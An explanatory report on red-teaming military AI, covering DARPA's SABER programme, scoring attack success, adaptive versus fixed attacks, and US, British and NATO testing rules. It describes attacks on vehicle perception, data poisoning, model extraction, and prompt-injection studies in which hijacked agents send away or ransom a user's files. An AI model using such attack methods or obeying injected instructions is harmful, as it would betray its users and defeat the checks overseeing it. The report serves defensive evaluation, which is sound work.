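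Under SABER's solicitation, the red team receives no database passwords, ready-made backdoors or model parameters in advance, although DARPA later said it would vary the team's access to see how much difference this makes. DARPA also plans to experiment with how easily the defenders can detect each attack, which matters because a crew that notices a false wall, for example, can drive around it.

The red team also needs enough trips without an attack for comparison. Suppose the truck completes nine of ten trips normally and four of ten under attack. If the attack did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6 percent of the time. Ten trips of each kind therefore strongly suggest that the attack works but don't prove it, and each additional trip uses range time, fuel and people.

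### Repair and retest

After the test, the red team demonstrates each weakness and the developers decide what to repair. A small change to the code often fixes an ordinary software flaw, but some weaknesses in learned models have no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied adversarial examples for over a decade with little progress. They recommend recording such a weakness as a class, listing each working attack under it, and adding protections around the model that make attacks harder.

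A repair can create a new weakness. If the developers make the truck stop whenever its camera and lidar disagree, it will hit fewer obstacles, but an enemy can then stop it by disturbing either sensor. Majumdar and colleagues therefore want organisations to verify that repairs don't introduce new problems. A retest should include the original attacks, some undisturbed trips and a fresh attempt to beat the repaired version. The fresh attempt is essential because, as the Go experiments showed, a defence can stop every known attack and still fall to a new one.

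### The established phases of cyber testing

This sequence follows one the US military already used for cyber security. The military's 2020 guidebook divided the work into six phases, and Bastian compared the state of AI testing in 2025 with those phases.

| Phase of cyber testing | What testers do | State of the AI equivalent in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the requirements | Decide what the system must withstand | Concepts only |
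| Characterise the attack surface | List the ways in | Concepts only |
| Cooperative vulnerability identification | Look for flaws with the developers | Isolated efforts |
| Adversarial developmental test | Attack the system while its design can still change | None |
| Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment | Examine the system with its owners in an operational setting | None |
| Adversarial assessment | Attack it as an enemy would | None |

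The cyber phases move from cooperative to adversarial testing twice, once during development and again in operational conditions. SABER aims to add the missing AI phases, extending cyber tests much as the National Academies had advised the Air Force to do.

The official terms have been changing. DAU, the Pentagon's training university for acquisition staff, announced in a webinar that new guidance would replace the six phases with a repeating cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting. CSIAC (2023), a Pentagon information centre, hosted a presentation that mapped the old phases onto a similar approach, with some automated and continuous tests. A cycle suits AI better than a single pass because a retrained model may have new weaknesses. The Navy's operational test force, OPTEVFOR (2025), still uses the older order, though. Its October 2025 handbook has a cooperative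 assessment followed by an adversarial one.

### SABER's two exercises

SABER's plan allows four months to prepare, nine for an exercise with an autonomous ground vehicle, nine for one with a small helicopter-style drone, and two to finish. Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, a government-led red team uses existing tools to establish a baseline. It uses the contractors' new tools in the other three, and DARPA scores the team on the damage it does and the time and cost required.

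| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders' aim | Cross terrain to a goal at a high average speed | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control |
| Attackers' aim | Lower the average speed | Make more missions fail |
| Expected sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, satellite navigation, lidar and radar | Cameras, possibly thermal imaging |
| Opportunities for attack | The vehicle follows fairly predictable paths | The drone can approach from any direction |

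In the first exercise, the attackers try to confuse the vehicle's perception, including its estimate of its position and its map of the surroundings. This could cause errors in the software that decides which ground is safe to cross. The attackers know roughly where the vehicle will go, so they can prepare the route, but they may have to deceive several sensors at once.

The drone in the second exercise uses AI to keep working when electronic warfare cuts off its human operator. If the attackers then mislead its cameras, nobody may be able to correct it. The attackers have fewer sensors to fool, but they can't predict the angle from which the drone will see a pattern on the ground.

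Bastian expects methods that cover both platforms to apply to new battlefield systems as well. But two platforms are a small sample. DARPA also told contractors to assume that the machines would operate independently, so the exercises may reveal little about swarms. Average speed is also an incomplete measure of harm, because an attack that hid a pedestrian from the vehicle might not slow it down.

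### What SABER leaves out

SABER covers attacks that work by affecting the AI. Changing the model's parameters so that a vehicle steers wrongly is in scope, but taking over the steering directly is not. DARPA also excludes generative AI, cyberattacks on the defenders' command centres and techniques classified above Secret. The programme does not include improving the defenders' systems, although the red team will give the defenders feedback.

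These limits help isolate the weaknesses that AI adds to a system, since existing cyber tests should already cover the steering. But a real enemy would choose whichever route was easiest. Even if the red team barely slowed the vehicle by attacking its AI, the vehicle might still be easy to stop another way. SABER will also provide little direct evidence about language-model systems such as those in Maven, despite their role in the Iran campaign.

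Majumdar and colleagues' criticism partly applies to SABER. SABER's red team examines much more than the model, but DARPA chose systems that other programmes had already developed, so it is too late to ask whether those systems should have used AI.

### Contracts and results so far

DARPA awarded the first publicly listed SABER contracts in February 2026. HigherGov's database of federal contracts lists a maximum value of $4,699,075 for Lockheed Martin's contract (*HR001126CE029*, 2026) and $3,888,370 for BAE Systems' (*HR001126CE030*, 2026). Both run through January 2028. BAE will develop techniques from all four PACE categories, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attack techniques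 and take part in field tests.

If the programme's schedule started with the February contracts, the ground-vehicle experiments were due in June, August and November 2026 and February 2027, and the drone exercise would run from March to November 2027. By early December 2026, neither DARPA nor its contractors had published any results.

That silence is weak evidence of how the attacks are going. Participants need Secret clearances to attend the exercises and DARPA's approval to publish, and the agency would have good reason not to publicize a weakness in a vehicle the Army might soon use. For now, SABER is useful as a design for such tests, but it has produced no public evidence of how exploitable the two machines are.

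### The limits of a red team from one's own side

A red team only imitates the enemy, so its results can understate or overstate how vulnerable a system is. The law and the rules of engagement stop it from bribing an engineer or shooting at a crew's truck to see how they react, and a week-long experiment leaves little time to adapt. But it may also have an unrealistic advantage, because it can learn from the developers what an enemy would have to steal.

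Finding people with the right skills is difficult. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that cyber red teams usually lack expertise in attacking machine learning, while specialists in machine-learning security may lack the operational skills of a hostile state's hackers. SABER tries to solve this by combining several contractors with government experts. The members still have to learn to work together. For example, a copied model is of little use if it reaches the pattern designer after the exercise.

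Testers who share a background may also overlook the same things. Majumdar and colleagues describe how Israeli intelligence, after failing to foresee the 1973 Yom Kippur War, set up a unit to argue against prevailing assumptions. Such a unit can help, but its members still come from the same organisation.

Shared blind spots can also make estimates of how many flaws remain too low. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in the truck and another, working separately, finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found about half of all the flaws, the truck has about 20, and the teams have missed about 4. Now suppose the teams trained together and 8 of their flaws are the same. The same calculation gives a total of 15, with only 1 missed. If there are really 20, they have missed 6.

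More varied teams would make such estimates more trustworthy. An infantry soldier may think of using a cardboard box where an engineer might calculate a pattern, and a foreign specialist may know how another army would approach the problem. SABER can include soldiers, but its clearance requirement excludes most foreign specialists and makes it hard for uncleared Americans to take part.

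## Scoring exploitation alongside effectiveness

After a week of attacking a driverless supply truck, a red team has logs, video and a list of the attacks that worked. Testers then need figures they can compare with the truck's ordinary performance. The table shows four ways to produce these figures, with invented results for a truck that must deliver supplies near the front line within 40 minutes.

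| Measure | Result for the truck | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 14 of 20 attacked trips failed | How many tries the attackers had, how serious each failure was, and how many trips would have failed anyway |
| Performance under attack | Average speed of 12 km/h | The truck's normal speed, and the worst single attack |
| Loss of mission success | On-time deliveries fell from 90% to 30% | The cause of each failure, and any harm that didn't delay the truck |
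| Performance against the attacker's budget | 75% on time after the attackers had a day to prepare, 30% after a month | The attackers' skill, and what a larger budget would achieve |

### What counts as a successful attack

Attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, but researchers count both in different ways. In the Gray Swan competition on prompt injection, about 3 percent of all attempts succeeded. But participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and Dziemian and colleagues report only 67,634 submissions. The success rate among submissions was 12.8 percent.

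The number of tries per target can matter even more. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that compared two ways of getting a language model to answer harmful requests. One method scored 89 percent, but it drew 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising. The other scored 31 percent with only one response per request. An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two scores don't show which method is better.

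Chouldechova and colleagues then sent one model 160 supposedly harmful requests without any attack technique, 50 times each, on a setting that made its answers more random. The model complied at least once with 83 percent of them. In an earlier comparison of 17 specialised techniques, the best scored 88 percent against the same model. The two studies judged success differently, so the five-point gap means little, but repetition alone apparently achieved most of what the techniques did.

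Calculating the effect of repeated attacks from their average success rate can give the wrong answer. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes attacks with five different goals on an AI agent. The average success rate was 57 percent on one try and 80 percent after 25. If every attack had had a 57 percent chance each time, 25 tries would almost certainly have beaten the agent in every case. Presumably nearly every try failed in some cases, which the average did not show.

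The average also did not reflect how much harm each attack would do. One goal was to make the agent send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to make it send away the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. CAISI found that the theft had a low success rate, but warns against ignoring it for that reason.

The judge who decides whether each attack worked can also make mistakes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge correctly labels 80 percent of the answers from each. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46 percent and 60 percent, because the judge tends to miss real successes against one system and count failed attacks as successes against the other. Observers at a vehicle trial could make the same kind of error, for instance by always attributing one truck's braking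 to the red team and another's to the terrain. Testers should agree on what counts as a success before the trial and check the judge's accuracy separately for each system.

### Averages, worst cases and missions

Measuring performance under attack avoids some of these problems because it shows what the system can still do. But an average across many attacks is a poor guide to what an enemy will do with the most effective ones. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences against printed or digital patches that hide people from a detector. They used 94 kinds of patch and 11 detectors, and scored detection of people by average precision, from 0 to 100. The results for four of the defences show how much an average across attacks can leave out.

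| Defence | Average score under attack | Worst score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 |

The average was 30.7 with no defence. The top three defences were within a point of each other on average, but almost 15 points apart in the worst case. A buyer who expects the enemy to find the most damaging patch should prefer NutNet.

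The same experiments show why testers should measure the outcome they care about, which for a commander is whether the detector finds people. Some earlier studies ranked defences only by how well they located patches, and NAPGuard was by far the best at that. But attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating patches.

Mission success is the metric closest to what a commander wants to know, and it reflects how the planner, the crew and everything else might compensate for an error. It also takes the most trips to measure. It can be misleadingly reassuring, for example when the truck arrives on time only because a soldier took over the driving. Testers should therefore record interventions and dangerous events separately.

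Plotting performance against the attacker's budget also shows how much effort an attack takes. Two trucks' performance might fall to 30 percent after a month of attacks, but a truck that collapses on the first afternoon is more exploitable than one still at 85 percent after three weeks. The curve only shows how well this red team did. A better team would push it lower, and performance may drop sharply just past the largest budget tested. In the Gray Swan competition, the total number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

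To draw the curve, testers also have to choose one kind of effort for the horizontal axis. A team that has one week with a stolen model may do more damage than a team that has a year without one, so testers may need a separate curve for each level of access.

### SABER's formula

DARPA's SABER programme combines damage, time and cost in a single score for its red team:

R = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

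P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T is the time needed to create and deliver the attack, and C is the attack's cost, each scaled so that the maximum is 1. The three θs are weights that add up to 1 and set how much each factor counts. R rises as attacks become more damaging (lower P), faster or cheaper. It is at least 1 and has no upper limit.

In a hypothetical example, two attacks on a ground vehicle that normally averages 10 km/h are scored with weights of 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost.

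| | Printed boards | Tracking laser |
|---|---|---|
| Speed under attack | 4 km/h | 2 km/h |
| P | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| T | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weighted sum | 0.2 + 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.375 | 0.1 + 0.225 + 0.2 = 0.525 |
| R | 2.67 | 1.90 |

The boards score higher although they do less damage. This ranking is defensible because an enemy could put up boards on many roads for the price of one laser. But the laser would score higher if performance counted for more than about 71 percent of the total, with the rest split evenly between time and cost.

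DARPA wants R to rise 10 percent above the first experiment's result by the second experiment, 20 percent by the third and 40 percent by the fourth. A red team that used the laser in the first experiment and the boards in the fourth would meet the final target exactly, even though the vehicle under attack would be moving twice as fast in the fourth as in the first. An attack that did nothing, took no time and cost nothing would have a P of 1 and an R of 2, which is higher than the laser's R. Testers could prevent this by requiring a minimum amount of damage before they calculate a score.

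Time and cost also mean different things to a red team and an enemy. DARPA told prospective contractors that their research costs and computing would count towards the score. That suits a programme with a fixed budget, but an enemy may have done its research years earlier, in peacetime, and have an attack ready on the day it needs one.

The solicitation for Bastian's programme presents the score as a way to explore trade-offs between attacks, lets the weights change between exercises, and acknowledges that R measures the red team more directly than it measures anything else. R can therefore rise by 40 percent because the testers have better tools, even if the vehicle hasn't changed. R also can't be used to compare the ground vehicle with the drone unless both are scored with the same weights and scaling.

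Bastian's slides call 1/R "a proxy measure for operational security risk", but 1/R is the weighted sum in the table, which is lower for attacks that are more damaging, quicker and cheaper, so it falls as the risk rises. The boards have a 1/R of 0.375 and the laser 0.525, which makes the boards the smaller risk by this measure even though they are the easier attack. An attack that stopped every vehicle instantly at no cost would have a 1/R of zero. 1/R would make more sense as a rough measure of how well a system resists attack.

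The other difficulty is that the slides define P as performance with an attack divided by performance without one, but for the drone exercise they list the mission failure rate as the numerator and the success rate as the denominator. Suppose a drone completes 80 percent of its missions normally and 20 percent under attack. P should be 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. Dividing the 80 percent failure rate under attack by the normal success rate instead gives 1, the value for an attack with no effect. An attack that has no effect leaves the failure rate at 20 percent, so it gets 0.25 and appears highly effective. The solicitation defines P correctly, as a ratio of performance measures, so this is probably a slip in the slides, but anyone who used them to calculate drone scores would reward the red team for failed attacks.

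### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. A failed one proves much less, and how much depends on the number of runs. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, deal with the same problem in medicine, where a small trial in which nobody is harmed may tempt researchers to call a drug harmless. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is:

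1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack's true success rate were above 9.5 percent, it would fail in all 30 trials less than 5 percent of the time.

| Runs without a success | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A limit of 9.5 percent may not be very reassuring, because an enemy who tried an attack with that success rate on ten trucks would have a 63 percent chance of stopping at least one. The limit also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble future ones. Thirty runs on the same afternoon, with the sun behind the camera, provide little evidence of how well the attack would work at dusk.

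More importantly, the limit applies only to the attack that the team tried. Thirty failures with a printed board put no statistical limit on how often a laser, or even a different board, would succeed. A team with time for 30 runs could instead try five attacks six times each, but if an attack fails all six times, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 39 percent. Trying many attacks makes sense when the team is looking for weaknesses. Repeated runs become more useful once the team has a short list, or the developers say they have fixed something.

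An attack can also fail because the testers made a mistake, such as printing a pattern in the wrong colours. They can check for this by trying the attack on an unprotected system it should beat. If it fails there too, they can't conclude anything about the defence from the result.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Replaying a fixed collection of known attacks takes little effort and lets testers compare software versions fairly. But a defence that stops those attacks may still fail against an attacker who adapts to it, as the Go experiments showed. Evidence from language models also strongly supports this.

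In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), adaptive attackers beat most of twelve defences for language models. Two of the defences are meant to keep a model focused on the user's request, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the request after any untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1 percent of the time, while an automated search that adapted to them succeeded more than 95 percent. The team also ran a contest with over 500 people, who beat every scenario they faced, including ones where the fixed attacks had never worked.

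Other tests also found that defences that resist known attacks can fail against attacks designed to beat them. CAISI and British testers built new attacks for a version of Claude that had become much better at resisting known ones. The success rate rose from 11 percent with the best existing attack to 81 percent with the best new one, on tasks that the testers hadn't used to develop it. That version dates from 2024, so the figures don't describe current models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50 percent of adaptive ones.

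Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power to test whether the defences could be beaten. The attacks succeeded, but the study did not measure how much effort they took or how the defences perform against attackers with different resources. An attack that needs a lot of resources might still be beyond some enemies.

A defense can still partly protect a system when attackers adapt to it. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tested a guard for AI agents by letting attackers revise their attacks against the finished version. The guard reduced the success rate of attacks on privacy and data from 43 to 8 percent, but in the most difficult category it reduced the rate only from 53 to 43 percent. The attackers had only three rounds of revision, so attackers with more rounds might do better.

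For object detectors, Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks easily got past one defence, SAC, but barely affected another, PAD. They attribute PAD's resistance partly to its complexity, which makes it hard to calculate the changes that would defeat it. This is only moderately reassuring, because an attacker can use trial and error instead. The resistance of two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, is more encouraging because they look for features that adversarial patches need to work, so a patch that hides those features is also a weaker attack.

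Fixed attacks are still useful for checking whether an old weakness has returned. Testers should measure new attacks in situations the red team did not practise on, as CAISI did.

### Reporting both results

A single score that averages ordinary and attacked performance can make very different systems look alike. A truck that succeeds on 95 percent of ordinary trips and 35 percent of attacked ones averages 65 percent, as does a truck that succeeds on 70 percent of ordinary trips and 60 percent of attacked ones. An army might sensibly want the first truck behind the lines and the second near the front.

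Saltini recommends developing metrics for how vulnerabilities would affect each area where armed forces use AI. One way is to report results by mission and threat level. These are invented figures for on-time deliveries by the supply truck.

| Mission | No attack | Local troops with a day to prepare | Specialists with a month and a captured older truck | Attackers with a copy of the current model |
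|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear roads | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | Not tested |
| Near the front | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 6 of 20 | Not tested |

The truck made 93 of 120 deliveries on time, or 78 percent. That figure is too low for the rear roads and far too high for a front-line road with specialist attackers nearby. It would also rise if the testers ran more trips in easy conditions.

Testers should report the number of trips as well as the percentage. Six successes in 20 trips is 30 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 12 to 54 percent. Testers should also write "not tested" rather than leave a blank, which a commander may read as a good result.

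The table also needs notes on the threat model behind each column, the attacks the red team tried and the software version, because results for one version may not apply to the next. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that models react to small changes in input and that developers change configurations quickly, both of which make it hard to generalise from a particular test.

### From a finding to a decision

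The army needs to respond to the result near the front. It could repair the truck, change how units use it, restrict it to safer roads or reject it. Each option has different drawbacks, and the table gives invented estimates of on-time deliveries.

| Response | No attack | Specialist attack | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 90% | 30% | None until an attack |
| Repair: slow down when lidar signals look suspicious | 80% | 65% | Another round of tests |
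| Changed tactics: send a soldier who can take over | 90% | 70% | One soldier at risk on each trip |
| Restricted use: rear roads only | 95% | 85% | Front-line units need other transport |
| Rejection | – | – | The army keeps using crewed trucks |

The repair lowers ordinary performance by ten points and raises performance under attack by 35, so it improves average performance if specialists attack more than about 22 percent of trips. The army can't look up the actual share of trips attacked because, as with the choice between two recognisers, the enemy decides how often to attack and may not attack if the repair works well.

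Defences differ widely in how much they slow or impair a system in ordinary use. Zheng and colleagues report that PAD takes about 30 seconds to process an image. A truck travelling at 10 metres a second would cover 300 metres in that time. In trials with printed patches, PAD also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the picture, which would be dangerous in a vehicle that has to avoid people. NutNet took about 0.07 seconds per image and gave better protection on average.

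Some defences barely reduce accuracy. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which reduces ordinary performance by less than 1 percent and comes with a mathematical proof that certain patches can't hide certain objects. The proof holds only within limits on the attack, such as the size of the patch. When Zheng and colleagues tested it within such limits against a single patch, one detector scored 68.5 with DetectorGuard and 87.4 with NutNet, which has no proof. A buyer may have to choose between a guarantee that covers fewer cases and a higher score that could drop under a new attack.

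Defending a language-model agent can likewise make it less useful. An agent that refused to open any document would be immune to prompt injection, but it would be useless to an intelligence staff. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* therefore measures both how often attacks succeed and how well a defended agent does its ordinary work.

Changing tactics can be quicker than fixing the system. The Department of Defense's guidebook calls for test results to inform the plan for how units will use a system, as well as its design. Saltini stresses the ability to return to manual control when something looks wrong. That helps only if the soldier notices in time and is still practiced enough to drive. Switching to manual also lets the enemy force the army back to manual driving at will, so a test should measure how well the unit performs after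 the switch.

Restricting a system's use makes sense when its weakness matters only on some missions. But a restriction to roads behind the front stops protecting anyone if the front moves or specialist attackers get past it, and a unit short of transport will be tempted to ignore the restriction. Commanders therefore need to know the reason for the rule as well as the rule itself.

Rejecting the truck makes sense if the army wanted it mainly for the front and no affordable repair or change of tactics reduces the risk enough. The army should compare the truck with whatever it would use instead. If crewed trucks also fail on most trips when specialists attack, rejecting the driverless one saves no deliveries and exposes drivers to the same attacks.

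## What the rules require and who carries out the tests

An army can decide whether to repair, restrict or reject a driverless truck only after testers have attacked it. The US rule that most directly requires such tests is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

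### What the manual requires

Live-fire testing traditionally meant shooting at vehicles and ships. For AI-enabled systems, the manual lists five things that testers must include.

| Required item | The manual's definition | What it could mean for a supply truck |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-AI techniques | None | Any attack aimed at the AI |
| Data poisoning | Manipulating data used in training, validation or testing | Retraining a copy of the model on corrupted pictures and measuring the damage |
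| Interrogation | Querying a system to obtain information or responses | Showing it many objects to learn what makes it brake |
| Evasion | Deceiving a system so that it fails at its function or gives inaccurate results | Putting printed boards beside the road |
| Extraction | Retrieving information or features from data using AI techniques | Copying the model from a captured truck |

The definition of extraction looks like a mistake, because it describes something people do with AI rather than an attack on it. A programme could satisfy the literal wording without trying to copy the model. The list is still useful, since a programme that skipped evasion or poisoning would clearly break the rule.

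The manual makes the five items compulsory, but operational testing of the model on its own only "may include" its performance under attack. The manual also sets no pass mark and doesn't specify what the attackers should know or how long they should have. Two programmes could both report that they had tested evasion, even if one gave its red team the trained model and three months and the other gave it a few printed boards and an afternoon. How much testing a system gets depends on an assessment of its risks.

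The manual addresses the problem that ordinary held-out test data resembles the training data. It requires testers to keep an independent dataset that the developers never see. This dataset must represent real operations and include examples unlike those in training, and testers should enlarge it over time. Testers with such a dataset might have tried DARPA's detector on a crawling Marine, but probably not on one in a cardboard box.

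The programme manager, the official who runs the purchase, must also give testers the training data, the trained models and the rights to use both. Test organisations are supposed to help write the contract so that it covers the model's architecture, its trained parameters and the developer's computing environment. This has to happen early, because a supplier that has signed a contract without those terms can refuse access or charge extra.

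### What the manual leaves out

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because test procedures for it are the most mature. It covers a vehicle recogniser, for example. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or other "advanced types of AI", which rules out an agent that learned to dogfight by trial and error and the language models in Maven and Agent Network. Some of the best evidence of exploitability concerns these excluded kinds of AI.

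Excluded systems are still covered by a broader instruction, DoDI 5000.98, which requires operational and live-fire testing of everything the Pentagon buys through its normal acquisition system. But testers who follow it have no AI-specific rule that calls for them to try attacks such as prompt injection.

The Pentagon promised to extend the manual once procedures for the excluded types matured. There is no public sign that it has done so, or that it has waived the manual for all systems. *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, the policy page of the test office, DOT&E, still listed the AI manual in July 2026. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists changes to other acquisition policies up to April 2026. DOT&E can approve exceptions for the programmes it oversees, and the manual doesn't require it to publish them, so exemptions for single systems would be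 harder to spot.

### What the guidebooks add

The Pentagon's developmental-testing office published two non-binding guidebooks for testers in 2025. The February guidebook on AI-enabled systems leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) discusses adversaries in more detail. It covers machines that act physically, but not decision aids such as Maven. It recommends attacking a system repeatedly with varied methods, changing the attacks as testers learn more, and checking each layer of defence. It also warns that testers' assumptions about the enemy may be wrong, and that there are few proven techniques for finding vulnerabilities in autonomous systems.

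The guidebook's most useful addition is testing after the army has accepted a system. Complete testing beforehand is often impossible, and many of the worst failures are very rare. The guidebook therefore recommends that red teams keep attacking fielded systems while other staff monitor the systems' performance. This costs money for as long as a system is in service and can disrupt the units that use it.

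The Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon since 2025) has a newer, binding rule. Its *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026) requires cyber tests before every formal decision to authorise a system under the department's security rules. The testers must be independent of the developers, and they use realistic enemy methods to try to disrupt the mission. The manual applies to all the department's systems, including prototypes, so it covers the software around a language model even though Manual 5000.101 does not apply to the model itself.

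### British and NATO rules

JSP 936, the directive on "dependable" AI that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, is mainly about responsibility. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers to answer for the risks of the AI they develop and use. Teams have to make the case that a system is reliable and secure throughout its life, and they refer the most serious risks upwards. An investigator could use the British rules to find out who accepted a risk, but the American manual is more helpful for checking whether anyone tried a particular kind of attack.

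NATO leaves most testing to its members. They agreed in the alliance's 2021 AI strategy to test the safety, security and robustness of AI applications across their life cycle, using NATO or national certification procedures. The revised strategy of July 2024 called for an alliance-wide network for testing AI. Sharing test sites would help smaller members that can't afford their own red teams. Sharing results is harder, because each country would have to tell the others how to defeat its equipment.

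### Who does the testing

Several organisations share the work in the United States.

| Organisation | Main role |
|---|---|
| Programme office | Buys the system and gives testers access, data and funding |
| Developer and developmental testers | Find faults while the design can still change |
| The services' operational test agencies | Run the operational tests |
| Live-fire test organisations | Test survivability, including the five AI items |
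| DOT&E | Approves test plans for major programmes and reports on the results |

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. His memorandum described the eliminated functions as redundant and not required by law, and estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. The services' test agencies kept their own crews, so the order did not directly stop any tests. It mainly reduced the number of people outside the services who can question whether a test was hard enough. Their scrutiny matters a great deal for AI because the manual leaves the difficulty of an attack to the testers' judgement.

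The staffing problem is one of expertise as well as numbers. According to the September guidebook, the Pentagon's experienced testers often have no background in autonomy, while its AI specialists often have none in military testing. Many test ranges were also built when machines were simpler, and they lack the software to evaluate autonomous behaviour. The guidebook warns that these gaps shift risk to the people who use the system.

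### The 2026 orders to move faster

The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that slow AI adoption. It sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

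Congress requires operational and survivability testing of major weapons, so the board can't abolish it. But the list of five AI items is in a departmental manual, so the board could presumably waive it. A programme might then carry out a legally required survivability test without anyone trying to fool the AI.

The strategy also directs the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. The department must treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. The order doesn't require the department to install every new model, but an office that fell behind would have to justify the delay. The department will judge its leading AI projects by how quickly they deploy, how much people use them and what effect they have on missions, but the strategy includes no measure of how well they resist attack.

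Testing remains part of the department's plans. Emil Michael, whose office runs the Barrier Removal Board, approved the new cyber-testing manual six weeks after the strategy came out. Two of the strategy's seven priority projects also involve preparing for an enemy that uses AI, one through trials with combat units and the other through simulation.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, combines orders to adopt AI faster with several on testing:

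- The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. The Pentagon was to do its part through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA).
- A joint strategy on AI risk, including baseline security practices, was due by the same date.
- A plan for computing facilities, due by 3 September, was to include an AI test range if Congress provided the money.
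- The Pentagon had until the same September date to update its directive on autonomy in weapons, and must now review it every year.

Kane and Chaudhry criticise the memorandum for providing no money for assurance, and they are right. They also criticise it for not identifying an office responsible for assurance and for demanding that new models be deployed within a month. But the public text gives specific officials the tasks above, and the one-month target comes from the January strategy. The memorandum also has a classified annex, which may contain other deadlines.

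### The case for speed

Supporters of faster fielding argue that a system cannot protect soldiers while it is still being tested. The January strategy asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but gives no figures for either risk. The September guidebook points out that existing equipment is also unsafe, since accidents with military systems kill several people every year even when trained operators are in control.

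The other argument is that armies learn faster in the field. The strategy calls for putting AI in operators' hands, collecting their feedback within days and "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". Ukraine's experience partly supports this. Excalibur's accuracy collapsed within months as Russian jamming improved, and a longer trial before delivery would not have prevented that. GAO (2025), which has no stake in the strategy, also told Congress that delivering complex weapons quickly requires new, iterative approaches to testing.

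Fast updates can protect a system if they remove the weakness that the enemy is working on. Suppose an enemy needs D days to find an attack on each new version, and the attack works until the next update, T days after the last one. When T is longer than D, the enemy has a working attack for this share of the time:

1 − D ÷ T

If the enemy needs 60 days to develop a working attack, updating every 180 days leaves the system exposed two-thirds of the time, and updating every 90 days leaves it exposed a third of the time. With monthly updates, the enemy never has enough time. This is the best argument for frequent updates, but it depends on each update forcing the enemy to start again. Updating more often doesn't help against an attack that still works after each update, and in the Gray Swan competition, attacks that had beaten one leading language model often worked on others as well.

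### The case for testing first

Field experience is best at revealing failures that somebody notices. Soldiers will complain about a truck that keeps stopping for shadows, but they may never report that it can't detect a certain kind of roadblock. An enemy who knows about that flaw has good reason to save it for an important battle. A red team can look for such flaws before the enemy uses them.

The September guidebook describes an extra safety check on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the compulsory airworthiness and safety reviews. Before a flight test, experts studied how the aircraft, its software and its human controllers could interact dangerously. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The case shows that the required reviews can miss many problems. However, the analysis covered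 accidents rather than enemy attacks, and one case can't show how often such a check is worth the time.

Kane and Chaudhry expect operators to bypass models they distrust. If they are right, rushing evaluation to get models into use sooner will defeat its purpose. They cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading language models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. The figures suggest that reliability varies widely, but they don't measure whether operators stop using unreliable tools. The Pentagon already plans to collect usage figures, so it could check this by comparing how often units use well-tested and hastily tested models. Heavy use alone would be weak evidence that a model is reliable, because operators can also trust a bad tool too much.

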